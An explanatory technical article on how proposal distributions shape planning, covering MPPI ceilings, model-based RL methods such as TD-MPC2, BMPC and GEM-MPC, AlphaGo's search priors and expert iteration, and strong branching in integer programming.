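$$\mathbb{E}_q[R] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \lambda \log Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*)$$

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The penalised score therefore reaches its maximum, $\lambda \log Z$, exactly when $q = q^*$. MPPI approximates $q^*$ by drawing samples from the proposal distribution $p(\tau)$ and weighting them by the exponential factor.

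In the quick/invest example with $\lambda = 1$, the two proposal models have very different ceilings.

| Proposal model | Ceiling | Probability of three invests under $q^*$ | Expected return under $q^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, 5% on invest | 3.04 | 13% | 3.87 |
| Even odds | 7.92 | 99.8% | 9.98 |

Both expected returns are above their ceilings, which is possible because the formula bounds the return minus the penalty and doesn't directly bound the return. The clone's return is 3.87 and its penalty is 0.82, so its penalised score is about 3.04.

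The ceiling also rises as $\lambda$ falls. For the clone it is 5.51 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 9.10 at $\lambda = 0.1$, and it approaches 10, the best return among the plans the clone could propose. At $\lambda = 0.5$, $q^*$ already puts 99% on three invests. In a real planner, however, a small $\lambda$ usually can't make up for poor proposals, because the formula averages over every plan the clone could propose, while the planner averages only over the plans it draws. A sample of 100 plans nearly always misses three invests, and no value of $\lambda$ can give weight to a plan that wasn't drawn. Over many such runs at $\lambda = 1$, the planner gives three invests about 1% of the weight on average, instead of the 13% in the table.

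Because the ceiling depends on an average over proposals, it is easy to see what each source of candidates contributes. If a share $m$ of the candidates comes from the learned policy and the rest from a broader distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{R/\lambda}\right] = (1-m)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{broad}}\left[e^{R/\lambda}\right] + m\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\left[e^{R/\lambda}\right]$$

The exponential puts most of the weight on rare, very good plans, so a small share of varied proposals can raise the ceiling a lot. Replacing 5 of 100 clone candidates with candidates from the even-odds model raises the ceiling at $\lambda = 1$ from 3.04 to 5.06. The chance that at least one candidate consists of three invests rises from 1.2% to about 49%.

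This works because the plans have only three steps and two options at each. On longer tasks, such as DeepSea, random sequences almost never succeed. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens even with a perfect model and value function. If only one of ten actions leads towards the reward at each step, the probability that 1,000 random sequences include one with the right action at every step is 0.63 over three steps and one in ten million over ten. An agent that took the action with the highest value at each step would solve the task.

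Narrow proposals can suit a planner that aims to bring a robot arm back to familiar situations, because actions far from the demonstrations are of little use to it. *Get Back Here* (Cideron, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2023) describes such a planner, which draws all of its 4,000 candidates from a behaviour-cloned policy plus a little noise. It has no task reward, and one version scores each candidate by how close it stays to states in the human demonstrations. In a can-sorting task, the planner did about as well as a group of clones with averaged outputs when the arm started near its usual position. When the start positions varied five times as much as in the demonstrations, the planner raised the success rate by 20–30%, without any practice in the new conditions.

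### Training the proposals on values

TD-MPC2, developed by Hansen and colleagues, trains its proposal policy to choose actions with high estimated value rather than to imitate, with a bonus for varied choices. Using a single set of training settings, it outperformed earlier methods across 104 simulated control tasks.

TD-MPC2's policy does less well when the robot has many joints. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared the policy acting alone with TD-MPC2's planner. The two did about equally well at making a simple two-legged walker run, but with a simulated humanoid and dog, the planner did well and the policy did poorly. This matters even if the robot always uses the planner, because the value at the end of each plan estimates the return the policy would get from there. A weak policy therefore makes the planner undervalue good states, as the clone's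 values did in the quick/invest example.

The value estimates can also be much higher than what the policy would earn. The planner chooses the robot's actions, so the recorded experience shows the results of the planner's choices. But the value function's training target uses the estimated value of the policy's next action. If the policy and the planner disagree, the robot may hardly ever take that action, so an error in that action's estimated value goes uncorrected. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)2*, measured the error in TD-MPC2 at 15% for a one-legged hopper with four action dimensions, 231% for a trotting dog and 2,159% for the running humanoid.

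Lin and colleagues use a small graph to show why good planning can leave such an error uncorrected. The graph has two final states, one of which has an inflated value estimate. From one starting point, the planner always reaches the better final state, so it never visits the overrated one or corrects its estimate. From another starting point, where the planner has to rely on that estimate, it goes to the wrong final state. An agent that followed the inflated estimate from the beginning would have visited the overrated state and corrected the error.

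Planning reduces the effect of value errors because the first few rewards come from the model. Under Lin and colleagues' worst-case bounds with a discount factor of 0.99, a planner that looks three steps ahead loses about a third as much from a given value error as a policy that acts greedily on its values. This helps explain how TD-MPC2 can perform well on many tasks with poor value estimates, but very large value errors can still cause large losses.

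Chang and colleagues found a case where adding a planner lowered performance. They gave TD-MPC2's planning procedure to MR.Q, a method that learns a model but acts without planning. MR.Q's scores fell across a set of simulated control tasks, while planning improved TD-MPC2 on nearly all of them, even though the two models were about equally accurate. They attribute the drop to overestimated values. To correct this, they trained several value functions and used the lowest estimate, which makes the planner cautious about unfamiliar actions. With this change, planning helped, and the resulting method outperformed leading methods, both those that plan and those that don't, across more than 50 tasks.

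### Cloning the planner

Another remedy is to train the policy to imitate the planner. Wang and colleagues' method, Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control (BMPC), does this by behaviour cloning on the planner's action distributions. The policy then helps the planner find better plans, which become the next training targets. Go programs distil their searches into a policy in a similar way. Because the policy imitates a search, it can improve as the search improves.

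However, the stored plans go out of date because each one reflects the policy and values when the planner made it. Replanning every example before each use would keep the targets current but take far too much computation. BMPC replans 20 stored examples after every tenth training update, or about 0.8% of the examples it trains on, and saves the new plans. This adds 10–20% to the training time. On seven hard dog and humanoid tasks, BMPC reached a high score in an average of 90,000 steps, compared with 360,000 for TD-MPC2. Its policy alone performed almost as well as its planner, so a robot that has to react quickly could use the policy without planning.

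To test whether better proposals had raised the planner's ceiling, Wang and colleagues added the cloned policy to TD-MPC2 as a source of proposals on two of the tasks and left value learning unchanged. Performance did not improve. It did improve when the system also learned the cloned policy's values. The ceiling formula takes the scores as given, so it does not capture gains from changing how values are learned.

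Cloning a planner can also narrow the proposals too early. If the 5% clone in the quick/invest example learns from 20 planning runs of 100 samples each, at $\lambda = 1$, there is a 78% chance that none of the samples is three invests. In that case the weights favour quick, because every other plan that includes an invest scores less than three quicks, and the average rate of investing in the finished plans falls to about 1.9%. A policy that copies this rate proposes three invests about once in 150,000 tries, compared with once in 8,000 for the original clone. With unlimited samples, the first round of cloning would instead raise the probability of three invests to 13%, and the second to 99%.

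### Staying near the planner

Lin and colleagues' method, TD-M(PC)², keeps TD-MPC2's value objective but adds a term that rewards the policy for staying close to the planner's recorded actions, which takes fewer than ten lines of code. The change more than doubled TD-MPC2's average score on the walking and balancing tasks of HumanoidBench, a set of tests with the 61-dimensional humanoid. It helped only slightly on seven dog and humanoid tasks from the older DeepMind Control Suite. A variant that only cloned the planner did nearly as well on the two tasks where Lin and colleagues tried it, which suggests that much of the gain came from avoiding unfamiliar actions. The method adds the extra term only after the value estimates pass a small threshold, because applying it from the start sometimes hindered learning.

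Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, put these methods on one scale. Their method, PO-MPC, trains the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_p)$$

where $\pi_p$ is a learned copy of the planner. This has the same form as the penalised score above, with single actions in place of plans, although $\lambda$ is now a training setting and not the planner's temperature. Setting it to zero gives TD-MPC2. As it grows without limit, the value term stops mattering and the method approaches BMPC. The table shows average scores after a million steps of training.

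| Method | Weight on staying near the planner | DeepMind Control Suite, 7 tasks | HumanoidBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | none | 886 | 255 |
| PO-MPC | $\lambda = 0.1$ | 940 | 532 |
| PO-MPC | $\lambda = 1$ | 939 | 723 |
| PO-MPC | $\lambda = 9$ | 938 | 744 |
| BMPC | cloning only | 936 | 590 |

On the easier set, any influence from the planner's choices is enough. On HumanoidBench, a mixture of value and imitation scored higher than either alone, though the 95% intervals overlap (438–912 for $\lambda = 9$ and 261–868 for BMPC). The difference is clearest on individual tasks, such as a simple balancing task where TD-MPC2 scored 66, BMPC 87 and PO-MPC 690. But on a harder balancing task, every method scored below 75. Imitating the planner helps little if it never finds a good plan, and Serra-Gomez and colleagues think such tasks need more exploration than any of the methods provide.

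Performance also depends on how the copy $\pi_p$ is fitted to the stored plans. KL divergence isn't symmetric, so there are two ways to fit a single Gaussian to them. If half the stored plans steer left and half steer right, minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_p \,\|\, \text{planner})$ tends to pick one side, while minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\text{planner} \,\|\, \pi_p)$ spreads the copy over both. The broad copy helped the humanoid learn to climb stairs when $\lambda$ was low, but it hurt performance in the simple balancing task, which requires precision.

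### Cloning only plans that beat the current proposals

GEM-MPC, which Serra-Gomez and Moerland introduced in September 2026, uses both a narrow and a broad clone of its planner. The narrow clone is the first proposal policy and concentrates on what the planner does most often. The second policy explores, maximising value under a KL penalty for diverging from the broad clone. Each policy supplies candidates to its own MPPI search, which gets half the sampling budget, and the robot follows whichever finished plan scores higher. Separate searches avoid averaging incompatible plans, such as passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right.

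The method also replaces BMPC's replanning with a gate. By the ceiling formula, cloning a plan should help if it raises the policy's average of $\exp(R/\lambda)$. Computing that average for whole plans would take many extra simulations, so GEM-MPC uses action values instead. It draws $N$ actions $a_i$ from the current clone and compares them with the stored action $a_P$. It clones the stored plan only if

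$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a_i)}{\lambda}\right) \le \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a_P)}{\lambda}\right)$$

The exponential makes this condition stricter than requiring the stored action to beat the average value of the clone's own actions. If those actions have values of 2 and 4 in equal numbers and $\lambda = 1$, the average is 3, but the stored action needs a value of at least 3.43. A similar gate selects the stored plans used to train the broad clone.

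Serra-Gomez and Moerland tested GEM-MPC on 14 HumanoidBench tasks with five runs each. The scores below are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results, and exclude one task that uses a different scale. "Replanning" means refreshing some stored plans, as BMPC does.

| Method | Score | 95% interval | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| PO-MPC without replanning | 697.0 | 354.5–918.5 | 6.4 |
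| PO-MPC with replanning | 728.0 | 431.3–918.5 | 14.0 |
| GEM-MPC, cloned policy only | 667.5 | 315.8–905.2 | 6.8 |
| GEM-MPC, exploring policy only | 605.0 | 273.8–868.0 | 7.0 |
| GEM-MPC, both policies, no gate | 738.9 | 391.6–929.0 | 8.3 |
| GEM-MPC | 762.5 | 436.2–930.1 | 9.2 |

Either policy alone did worse than the older method without replanning, so the benefit comes from combining them. The gate added 23.6 points and about an hour of training time. But the confidence intervals overlap almost completely, and five runs per task are too few to establish that GEM-MPC's lead of 34.5 points over PO-MPC is real. The reduction in training time from 14.0 hours to 9.2 is much better supported.

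The share of stored plans that passed each gate soon fell below half and ended at around 20%. Serra-Gomez and Moerland take this as a sign that many old plans become useless or harmful as the planner improves. The higher score with the gate fits this interpretation, but the acceptance rate alone isn't enough to confirm it. If the value function overrates some of the clone's own actions, the threshold rises and the gate rejects good plans too.

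The quick/invest example shows how much the gate depends on learned values. Suppose the planner has found and stored the plan of three invests. The gate uses the clone's values, which are about 1.9 for investing first and 2.9 for taking quick first. At $\lambda = 1$ the bar is about 2.87, so the gate rejects the first step of the best plan. The third step passes easily, because after two invests another one is worth 10 and quick is worth 1. Once the clone has learned that step, the value of the second invest rises, and then that of the first. The policy can therefore learn the plan backwards from its last step, as long as the stored data keeps those later states and the value function learns from them.

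A gate can also use simulated results instead of learned values. In *Accelerating Visual Policy Learning with Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control*, Liu, You and colleagues (2026) train policies for a four-legged robot and a humanoid to follow reference movements. At regular intervals, a sampling planner tries to improve a short stretch of movement. The policy clones the new plan only if the plan's simulated score reaches a fixed minimum and beats the starting plan's by a set margin. The weight on cloning falls during training, so later learning relies more on directly optimising the tracking reward.

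This gate compares simulator scores, so inflated value estimates can't affect it. But the scores measure only how closely a short segment follows the reference, not what happens afterwards, and Liu and colleagues say that passing the gate does not guarantee a better return for the policy. The test is also weaker for policies that use depth cameras. To avoid rendering images, the starting plan consists of zero actions, so a new plan has to score higher than zero actions rather than higher than what the current policy would do. Liu and colleagues combined the trained policies into one that ran on a real four-legged robot without a planner. The robot trotted, crawled under obstacles and cleared hurdles.

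### Prediction accuracy and long-range planning

All these methods also depend on the world model that simulates the candidates. Engineers usually train it to predict the next step, so one-step prediction error is a natural way to choose between models. This error is another proxy target, and it can be as short-sighted as one-step gain.

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found an example in August 2026 while reproducing LeWorldModel, a world model that learns from images. In the test, a point had to reach a goal in an arena of two rooms joined by a door. The goals lay 25 or 100 frames ahead in recorded episodes, and the planner had 50 or 150 steps to reach them. Singh compared three trained models on the same 50 episodes per setting. The table gives their prediction error relative to assuming that nothing moves, so lower is better.

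| Model | One-step error | Near goals, 50 steps | Far goals, 50 steps | Far goals, 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's earlier version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Original released model | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

Success rose as prediction error fell for near goals, but the least accurate model was by far the best at reaching distant ones. With 50 steps, the two more accurate models ended an average of 122.5 and 116.6 units from the goal, farther than random actions (111.1), while the least accurate model ended 40.5 units away. Extra time helped that model a great deal but helped the others very little, because the others were overshooting as well as running out of steps.

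Singh suggests that a more accurate model may produce sharper differences between scores, which push the planner towards extreme actions. The score depends only on where a plan ends, so it does not penalise going too fast on the way. Singh did not test this explanation. The least accurate model also used a single frame as input, while the other two used three. Each model came from a single training run, and 50 episodes are too few to establish that the corrected version's lead on near goals is real. The gap on far goals is too large for the choice of episodes to explain, but three models are too few to determine whether accuracy or the number of input frames caused it.

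This result concerns the world model rather than the proposals, because the planner drew its candidates from a general-purpose optimiser, not a cloned policy. The scorer may also have been at fault, as it was in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*.

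## Go: human-like moves as a guide to search

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. The rules determine exactly which position follows each move, so a Go program doesn't need a learned world model. The difficulty is the number of possible games, since a typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves. The only reward comes at the end, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

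Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional at the full game without a handicap when it defeated the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in October 2015. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner with the same two parts as the robot planners: a policy network that proposes moves and a value network that scores positions. The policy network that AlphaGo used in its search was trained to imitate human players.

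### How the prior steers the search

AlphaGo uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, has a simpler version, described by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Each simulation has three steps:

1. Start at the current position and keep choosing the move with the highest selection score, until the path reaches a position that the tree has not yet expanded.
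2. Run the network on that position. It outputs a prior, which is a probability for each legal move, and an estimate of who will win.
3. Go back along the path, add one to the visit count of each move on it, and update each move's average value.

When the simulations run out, the program at full strength plays the move with the most visits. The selection score of move $a$ in position $s$ is $Q(s,a) + U(s,a)$, where $Q$ is the average value of the simulations that went through the move and $U$ is a bonus:

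$$U(s,a) = c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $P$ is the prior, $N$ is the visit count and $c$ is a constant that sets the level of exploration. The bonus is proportional to the prior, shrinks each time the search visits the move, and grows slowly while the search visits other moves. The search therefore tries moves with a high prior early, but keeps returning to them only if their value is high.

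AlphaGo depended heavily on its prior. In a tournament between versions of the program, the full version had an Elo rating of 2,890. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. A version with a much simpler prior, based on local patterns of stones, was rated 2,077. The policy network playing alone, without search, was rated 1,517.

### When a good move goes untried

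Suppose the search favours one move, and the estimated value of a neglected move is 0.1 lower. Take $c = 1$ and ignore the favoured move's own bonus. The neglected move has no visits, so after $N$ simulations its bonus is $P\sqrt{N}$. The search first tries it when this bonus makes up the gap:

$$P\sqrt{N} \ge 0.1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad N \ge \left(\frac{0.1}{P}\right)^2$$

The search first tries a move with a prior of 0.01 after about 100 simulations, and a move with a prior of 0.001 after about 10,000. This number grows with the square of $1/P$. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move in self-play, so under these assumptions its search would never try the second move, however good it was. Independent sampling reaches low-probability candidates sooner, since a candidate with probability 0.001 turns up about once in 1,000 draws.

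The exact numbers depend on the settings. If the favoured move has nearly all the rest of the prior, counting its bonus raises the two waits to about 260 and 11,900 simulations. AlphaGo set $c$ to 5, which divides the simple estimates by 25, to 4 and 400. The wait also grows with the gap in value between the moves. AlphaGo Zero starts every unvisited move at a value of 0, so a gap of 0.1 means the favoured move is worth 0.1. If the program is well ahead and the favoured move is worth 0.5, a move with a prior of 0.01 waits for 2,500 simulations instead of 100.

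A single visit may not be enough either. If the neglected move still looks 0.1 worse after its first visit, the search visits it again only when the total number of simulations has quadrupled. In a search of 1,600 simulations, a move with a prior of 0.01 gets about four visits. The search will therefore miss a move whose benefit appears only after a long, precise sequence, unless the value network rates it highly early on.

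AlphaGo Zero counters this in self-play by adding noise to the prior at the current position. It replaces each move's probability $p$ with $0.75p + 0.25\eta$, where $\eta$ is the move's random share of the noise. The shares add up to 1, and a few moves get most of the noise. If a move with a prior of 0.001 gets a fifth of the noise, its prior rises to about 0.05, and the search tries it after about four simulations. Positions deeper in the tree get no noise, so if a plan depends on an unlikely follow-up move, the noise can't help with that move until the game reaches the position where it would be played.

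### The weaker player was the better guide

Silver and colleagues trained the imitation network by behaviour cloning on about 30 million positions from strong amateurs' games on an internet Go server. The version used in AlphaGo matched the human move in 55.4% of test positions. A larger, slower version reached 57.0%, while the best earlier result from another group was 44.4%.

A copy of the imitation network was then trained by reinforcement learning. It played against earlier versions of itself, and training made its moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. This is return optimisation with a reward that comes only at the end of the game, so every move gets the same credit for the result. Without search, the trained copy won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network.

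AlphaGo played better with the imitation network as its prior than with the stronger reinforcement-learning network. Silver and colleagues presumed, without claiming to have tested it, that this was because humans select a diverse set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning optimises for the single best one.

The selection rule shows how this could work. Suppose that both networks give the wrong move the highest prior, and that the right move has a prior of 0.05 from the imitation network and 0.001 from the reinforcement-learned network. With the same gap of 0.1 and $c = 1$, the search tries the right move after 4 simulations with the imitation network and after 10,000 with the reinforcement-learned one. The difference hardly affects either network when it plays alone, because both usually play the move they rate most probable. Return optimisation also gives no incentive to keep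 probability on alternatives, because any probability on a move that wins slightly less often than the favourite lowers the expected return. Similarly, the even-odds model in the quick/invest example was a slightly worse player than the clone but a much better source of plans.

Researchers can also reward variety directly. *Diversifying AI* (2023) adds diversity bonuses to AlphaZero, a later program from the same family, and examines whether the resulting policies play chess differently.

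AlphaGo's value function did benefit from return optimisation. It worked better in the search when it was based on the reinforcement-learned network's play than when it was based on the imitation network's. Human games were poor training data for the value network because successive positions are nearly identical and share one result, so the network memorised results. Its squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues instead generated more than 30 million self-play games and took one position from each, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234.

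The best version of AlphaGo got its proposed moves by imitating human players and its scores from a policy trained to win. The proposals worked because strong players choose moves with the rest of the game in mind, whereas the labels in the quick/invest example were based on only one step.

Imitation accuracy predicted well how strongly a cloned network played alone, but predicted poorly how useful it was in a search. The table shows how each network did against the one AlphaGo used, first when choosing moves directly and then when supplying the prior for a search.

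| Policy network | Matches human move | Wins without search | Wins with search | Time per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 54.6% | 36% | 53% | 2.8 ms |
| Medium (used in AlphaGo) | 55.4% | 50% | 50% | 4.8 ms |
| Large | 55.9% | 67% | 55% | 7.1 ms |
| Large, averaged over eight board orientations | 57.0% | 69% | 5% | 55.3 ms |

The most accurate network won the most games on its own, but it won almost none with search because it took more than ten times as long to evaluate a position. The small network lost most of its games without search, but it was fast enough to guide search slightly better than AlphaGo's own network.

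### Imitating the search

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. A single network supplies both the prior and the value, and its weights start at random. Training repeats the following loop:

1. The program plays against itself. It runs a search before each move, guided by the best network so far.
2. It stores each position with the search's visit shares $\pi$, meaning the fraction of visits that each move received, and with the final result $z$.
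3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities $p$ match $\pi$ and its value estimate $v$ matches $z$.
4. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55%.

Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the training loss for one position is

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a) \log p(a)$$

The second term is the behaviour-cloning loss, with the search as demonstrator. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games, using the same loss but with all the probability in $\pi$ on the move the human played and a smaller weight on the value term. Both networks therefore learned moves by imitation, but from different labels. Search labels come from looking ahead with a value function trained on final results, so copying them also copies information about the long run.

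The depth of the search can change the label it produces. In the quick/invest example, a search through all three choices labels the first one "invest", while a one-step search that relies on the old clone's values labels it "quick". *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) makes the same distinction, describing AlphaZero's search as a multi-step improvement of the policy rather than a greedy one-step improvement. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that planning as well as possible within a set of positions, using the current policy's values wherever play leaves the set, is at least as good as choosing the best single move and then following the current policy.

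After 3 hours of self-play training, AlphaGo Zero's games centred on capturing stones, as a human beginner's do. After 19 hours, they showed the basics of influence and territory, whose benefits come much later in the game.

The human-trained network started out stronger and always predicted human moves better. It matched 54.3% of moves in professional games, against 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days. But the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train, and after 72 hours won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. A larger self-taught network, trained for 40 days, matched 51.3% of professional moves, still fewer than the much weaker human-trained player.

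Search was still needed after distillation. The larger network was rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, whereas cloned policies for simulated robots almost matched the planners they imitated. Across a range of control tasks and games, including Go on a 9-by-9 board, *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* found planning most useful during training, for computing learning targets and generating data. In full-sized Go, planning is evidently needed during play as well.

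### Expert iteration in Hex

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently developed the same loop and called it expert iteration, with the search as the expert and the network as its apprentice. They tested the method on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.

The first clone imitated a plain search that ran 10,000 simulations per move without a network. After several rounds of extra data, the clone played about as well as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. With the clone as a prior, the same kind of search won 97% of its games against the plain version. The network roughly doubled the time each simulation took, so a fair comparison is a plain search with twice as many simulations, which won only 56%. After further rounds, later clones comfortably beat earlier searches,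 which a clone of a fixed search could not be expected to do.

Anthony and colleagues also compared training a network on only the move that the search chose with training it on the visit shares of all the moves. The two networks failed to predict the chosen move at similar rates, in 47.0% and 47.7% of positions, but the one trained on visit shares was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo points. Visit shares show when two moves are almost equally good, so the network can focus on decisions where a mistake would do serious harm. They also keep information about the alternatives, which later searches need.

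### What the visit counts optimise

AlphaGo's designers wrote the selection rule by hand. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, show that it approximately solves a problem much like the one behind the robot planners' ceiling. If $p$ is the prior and $Q$ holds the search's value estimates, the visit shares approach the distribution $y$ that maximises

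$$\sum_a y(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, y), \qquad \lambda_N = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{k + N}$$

where $k$ is the number of legal moves. The penalty for leaving the prior falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$ once there are many more simulations than moves. A longer search therefore relies more on its own values and less on imitation.

For example, suppose two moves have priors of 0.99 and 0.01, and the search's value estimates already correctly show that the second is better by 0.1. With $c = 1$, the penalty weight is about 0.1 after 100 simulations, and the solution gives the better move only 10% of the visits. After 1,600 simulations, the weight is about 0.025 and the better move gets 75%. Robot planners that use MPPI apply the KL penalty in the other direction, which would give the better move only 3% at the first weight and 36% at the second.

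This example assumes correct values for both moves, but the search can't estimate a move's value without visiting it or having a separate prediction for it. Grill and colleagues point out that the visit shares improve the prior only for moves the search has tried at least once. In AlphaGo Zero's training, an unvisited move gets a label of zero, so the network learns to give it an even lower prior, and later searches take even longer to try it. Small search budgets also make the labels coarse, since five simulations can only produce shares in steps of 20%.

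Grill and colleagues modified MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game, to use the exact solution instead of the visit shares. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the change helped a lot with 5 simulations per move but only slightly with 50. With 5 simulations, most of the gain came from better training labels.

### Searching with very few simulations

When there are fewer simulations than moves, a search can make a policy worse. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example in which three moves are worth 0, 0 and 1, and their prior probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The policy alone earns 0.2 on average. A search that tries the two most probable moves and plays the better one earns 0, because it never tries the third.

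Danihelka and colleagues address this by sampling the candidates at random, without repeats, in proportion to the prior. They add a random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each move's prior and keep the moves with the highest totals. With two candidates, the third move is in the sample 49% of the time, so a planner that picks the most valuable candidate averages about 0.49. Sampling with repeats would give 0.36. The full method chooses the candidate with the highest sum of random number, log prior and scaled value. Danihelka and colleagues prove that the expected value of this choice is never below that of a move drawn from the prior, as long as the search evaluates its candidates correctly.

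With larger budgets, the method starts with up to 16 candidates and discards the weaker half after each round of simulations. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026), which describes the same procedure, adds that the program plays the surviving move instead of drawing one from the visit counts. For training, unvisited moves get the policy's estimated average value instead of a label of zero. The search then changes their priors only indirectly, because all the probabilities must add up to 1.

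On 9-by-9 Go, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned with 2. On the full board with 400 simulations, the Gumbel version did at least as well as MuZero. Even with plenty of simulations, starting the search from only four candidate moves slowed learning on the small board.

In October 2026, Oren and colleagues improved on this method by taking account of how reliable each value estimate is. Their rule changes the prior $p$ to

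$$p'(a) \propto p(a)\,\exp\left(\frac{A(a)}{\eta(a)}\right), \qquad \eta(a) = \beta\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2(a)}{\tau^2}\right)$$

$A(a)$ is how much better the move looks than the policy's average, and $\sigma^2(a)$ is the uncertainty of that estimate, which is assumed to be inversely proportional to the number of visits. The constants $\beta$ and $\tau$ control how strongly the values change the prior. If both are 1 and a single visit has an uncertainty of 1, an apparent advantage of 1 multiplies a move's weight by 1.6 after one visit and by 2.6 after sixteen. Likewise, one bad simulation lowers a promising move's weight less than sixteen bad simulations do.

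On 9-by-9 Go, the new rule was on average 108 Elo points stronger than the Gumbel version of AlphaZero over five training runs, enough to win about 65% of games. Oren and colleagues then had the network predict a separate value for every move, including moves the search had not visited. This raised the lead to 277 points, enough to win about 83% of games. The same predictions weakened the older method, probably because it gave uncertain estimates as much weight as reliable ones.

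## Integer programming: copying a one-step branching rule

Researchers in integer programming have trained networks to copy a rule that looks exactly one step ahead, much like the labels in the quick/invest example, whereas AlphaGo Zero's network copied a search that looked many moves ahead. An integer program is a problem of finding the best value of a linear formula when some variables must be whole numbers, such as how many crews to send or which warehouses to open.

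The learned model also has a different role here than in Go, where it suggests moves and a search checks them. In integer programming, it makes the branching decisions itself, and nothing compares its choices with the alternatives, so its errors directly affect the search.

### Branch and bound

Commercial solvers such as Gurobi and CPLEX, and academic ones such as SCIP, all use a method called branch and bound, according to Scavuzzo, Lodi and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Augmented Branch and Bound for Mixed Integer Linear Programming*. A small example comes from a construction by Cheng and Basu (2026), in *Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut*. The task is to maximise $6x + 5y$, where $x$ and $y$ must each be 0 or 1, subject to

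$$10y - 70x \le 3, \qquad 10x + 16y \le 17, \qquad 13x + 10y \le 14$$

1. Relax the problem by letting $x$ and $y$ take any value between 0 and 1. This leaves a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The best point is $x = 0.5$, $y = 0.75$, with a value of 6.75. No whole-number solution can beat this, so 6.75 is an upper bound.
2. Pick a variable with a fractional value. Both qualify, so take $y$.
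3. Split the problem into one version with $y = 0$ and one with $y = 1$, and relax each. With $y = 0$ the best point is $x = 1$, which is a whole-number solution worth 6. With $y = 1$ the best point is $x = 0.1$, worth 5.6.
4. Prune any version that has no solution or whose bound is no better than the best whole-number solution so far. The version with $y = 1$ can't beat 6, so the search is over.

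On larger problems, the solver repeats these steps and builds a tree in which each node is one version of the problem. The tree above has three nodes. Splitting on $x$ first instead gives a bound of 1.5 for $x = 0$ and 6.5 for $x = 1$, and $y$ is still fractional in both. The solver then has to split the $x = 1$ version on $y$, so the tree has five nodes.

Both trees give the same answer and a proof that it is the best. The choice of variable affects only the amount of work, which researchers usually measure by the number of nodes in the finished tree. In reinforcement learning terms, the return is minus the size of the tree, which can be measured only when the search ends. Tree size is a proxy for running time, since a rule that takes longer to make each choice can build a smaller tree and still finish later.

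### Strong branching and its clone

Strong branching tries out every candidate before choosing one. For each fractional variable $j$, it solves both of the relaxed problems that a split would create and measures how far the bound falls in each. If the falls are $\Delta_j^0$ and $\Delta_j^1$, the usual score is

$$\text{score}(j) = \max(\Delta_j^0, \eta) \cdot \max(\Delta_j^1, \eta)$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number, such as $10^{-6}$, that stops a fall of zero from wiping out the whole score. The solver splits on the variable with the highest score. Dey, Dubey and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical and Computational Analysis of Full Strong-Branching*, describe it as the rule known to produce the smallest trees in practice. It is also very slow, because a node with 50 fractional variables needs 100 extra linear programs for one decision. Most solvers therefore apply it only to variables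 with little history and otherwise rely on how much past splits on the same variable helped, as Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Branch and Bound in Mixed Integer Linear Programming Problems*, explain.

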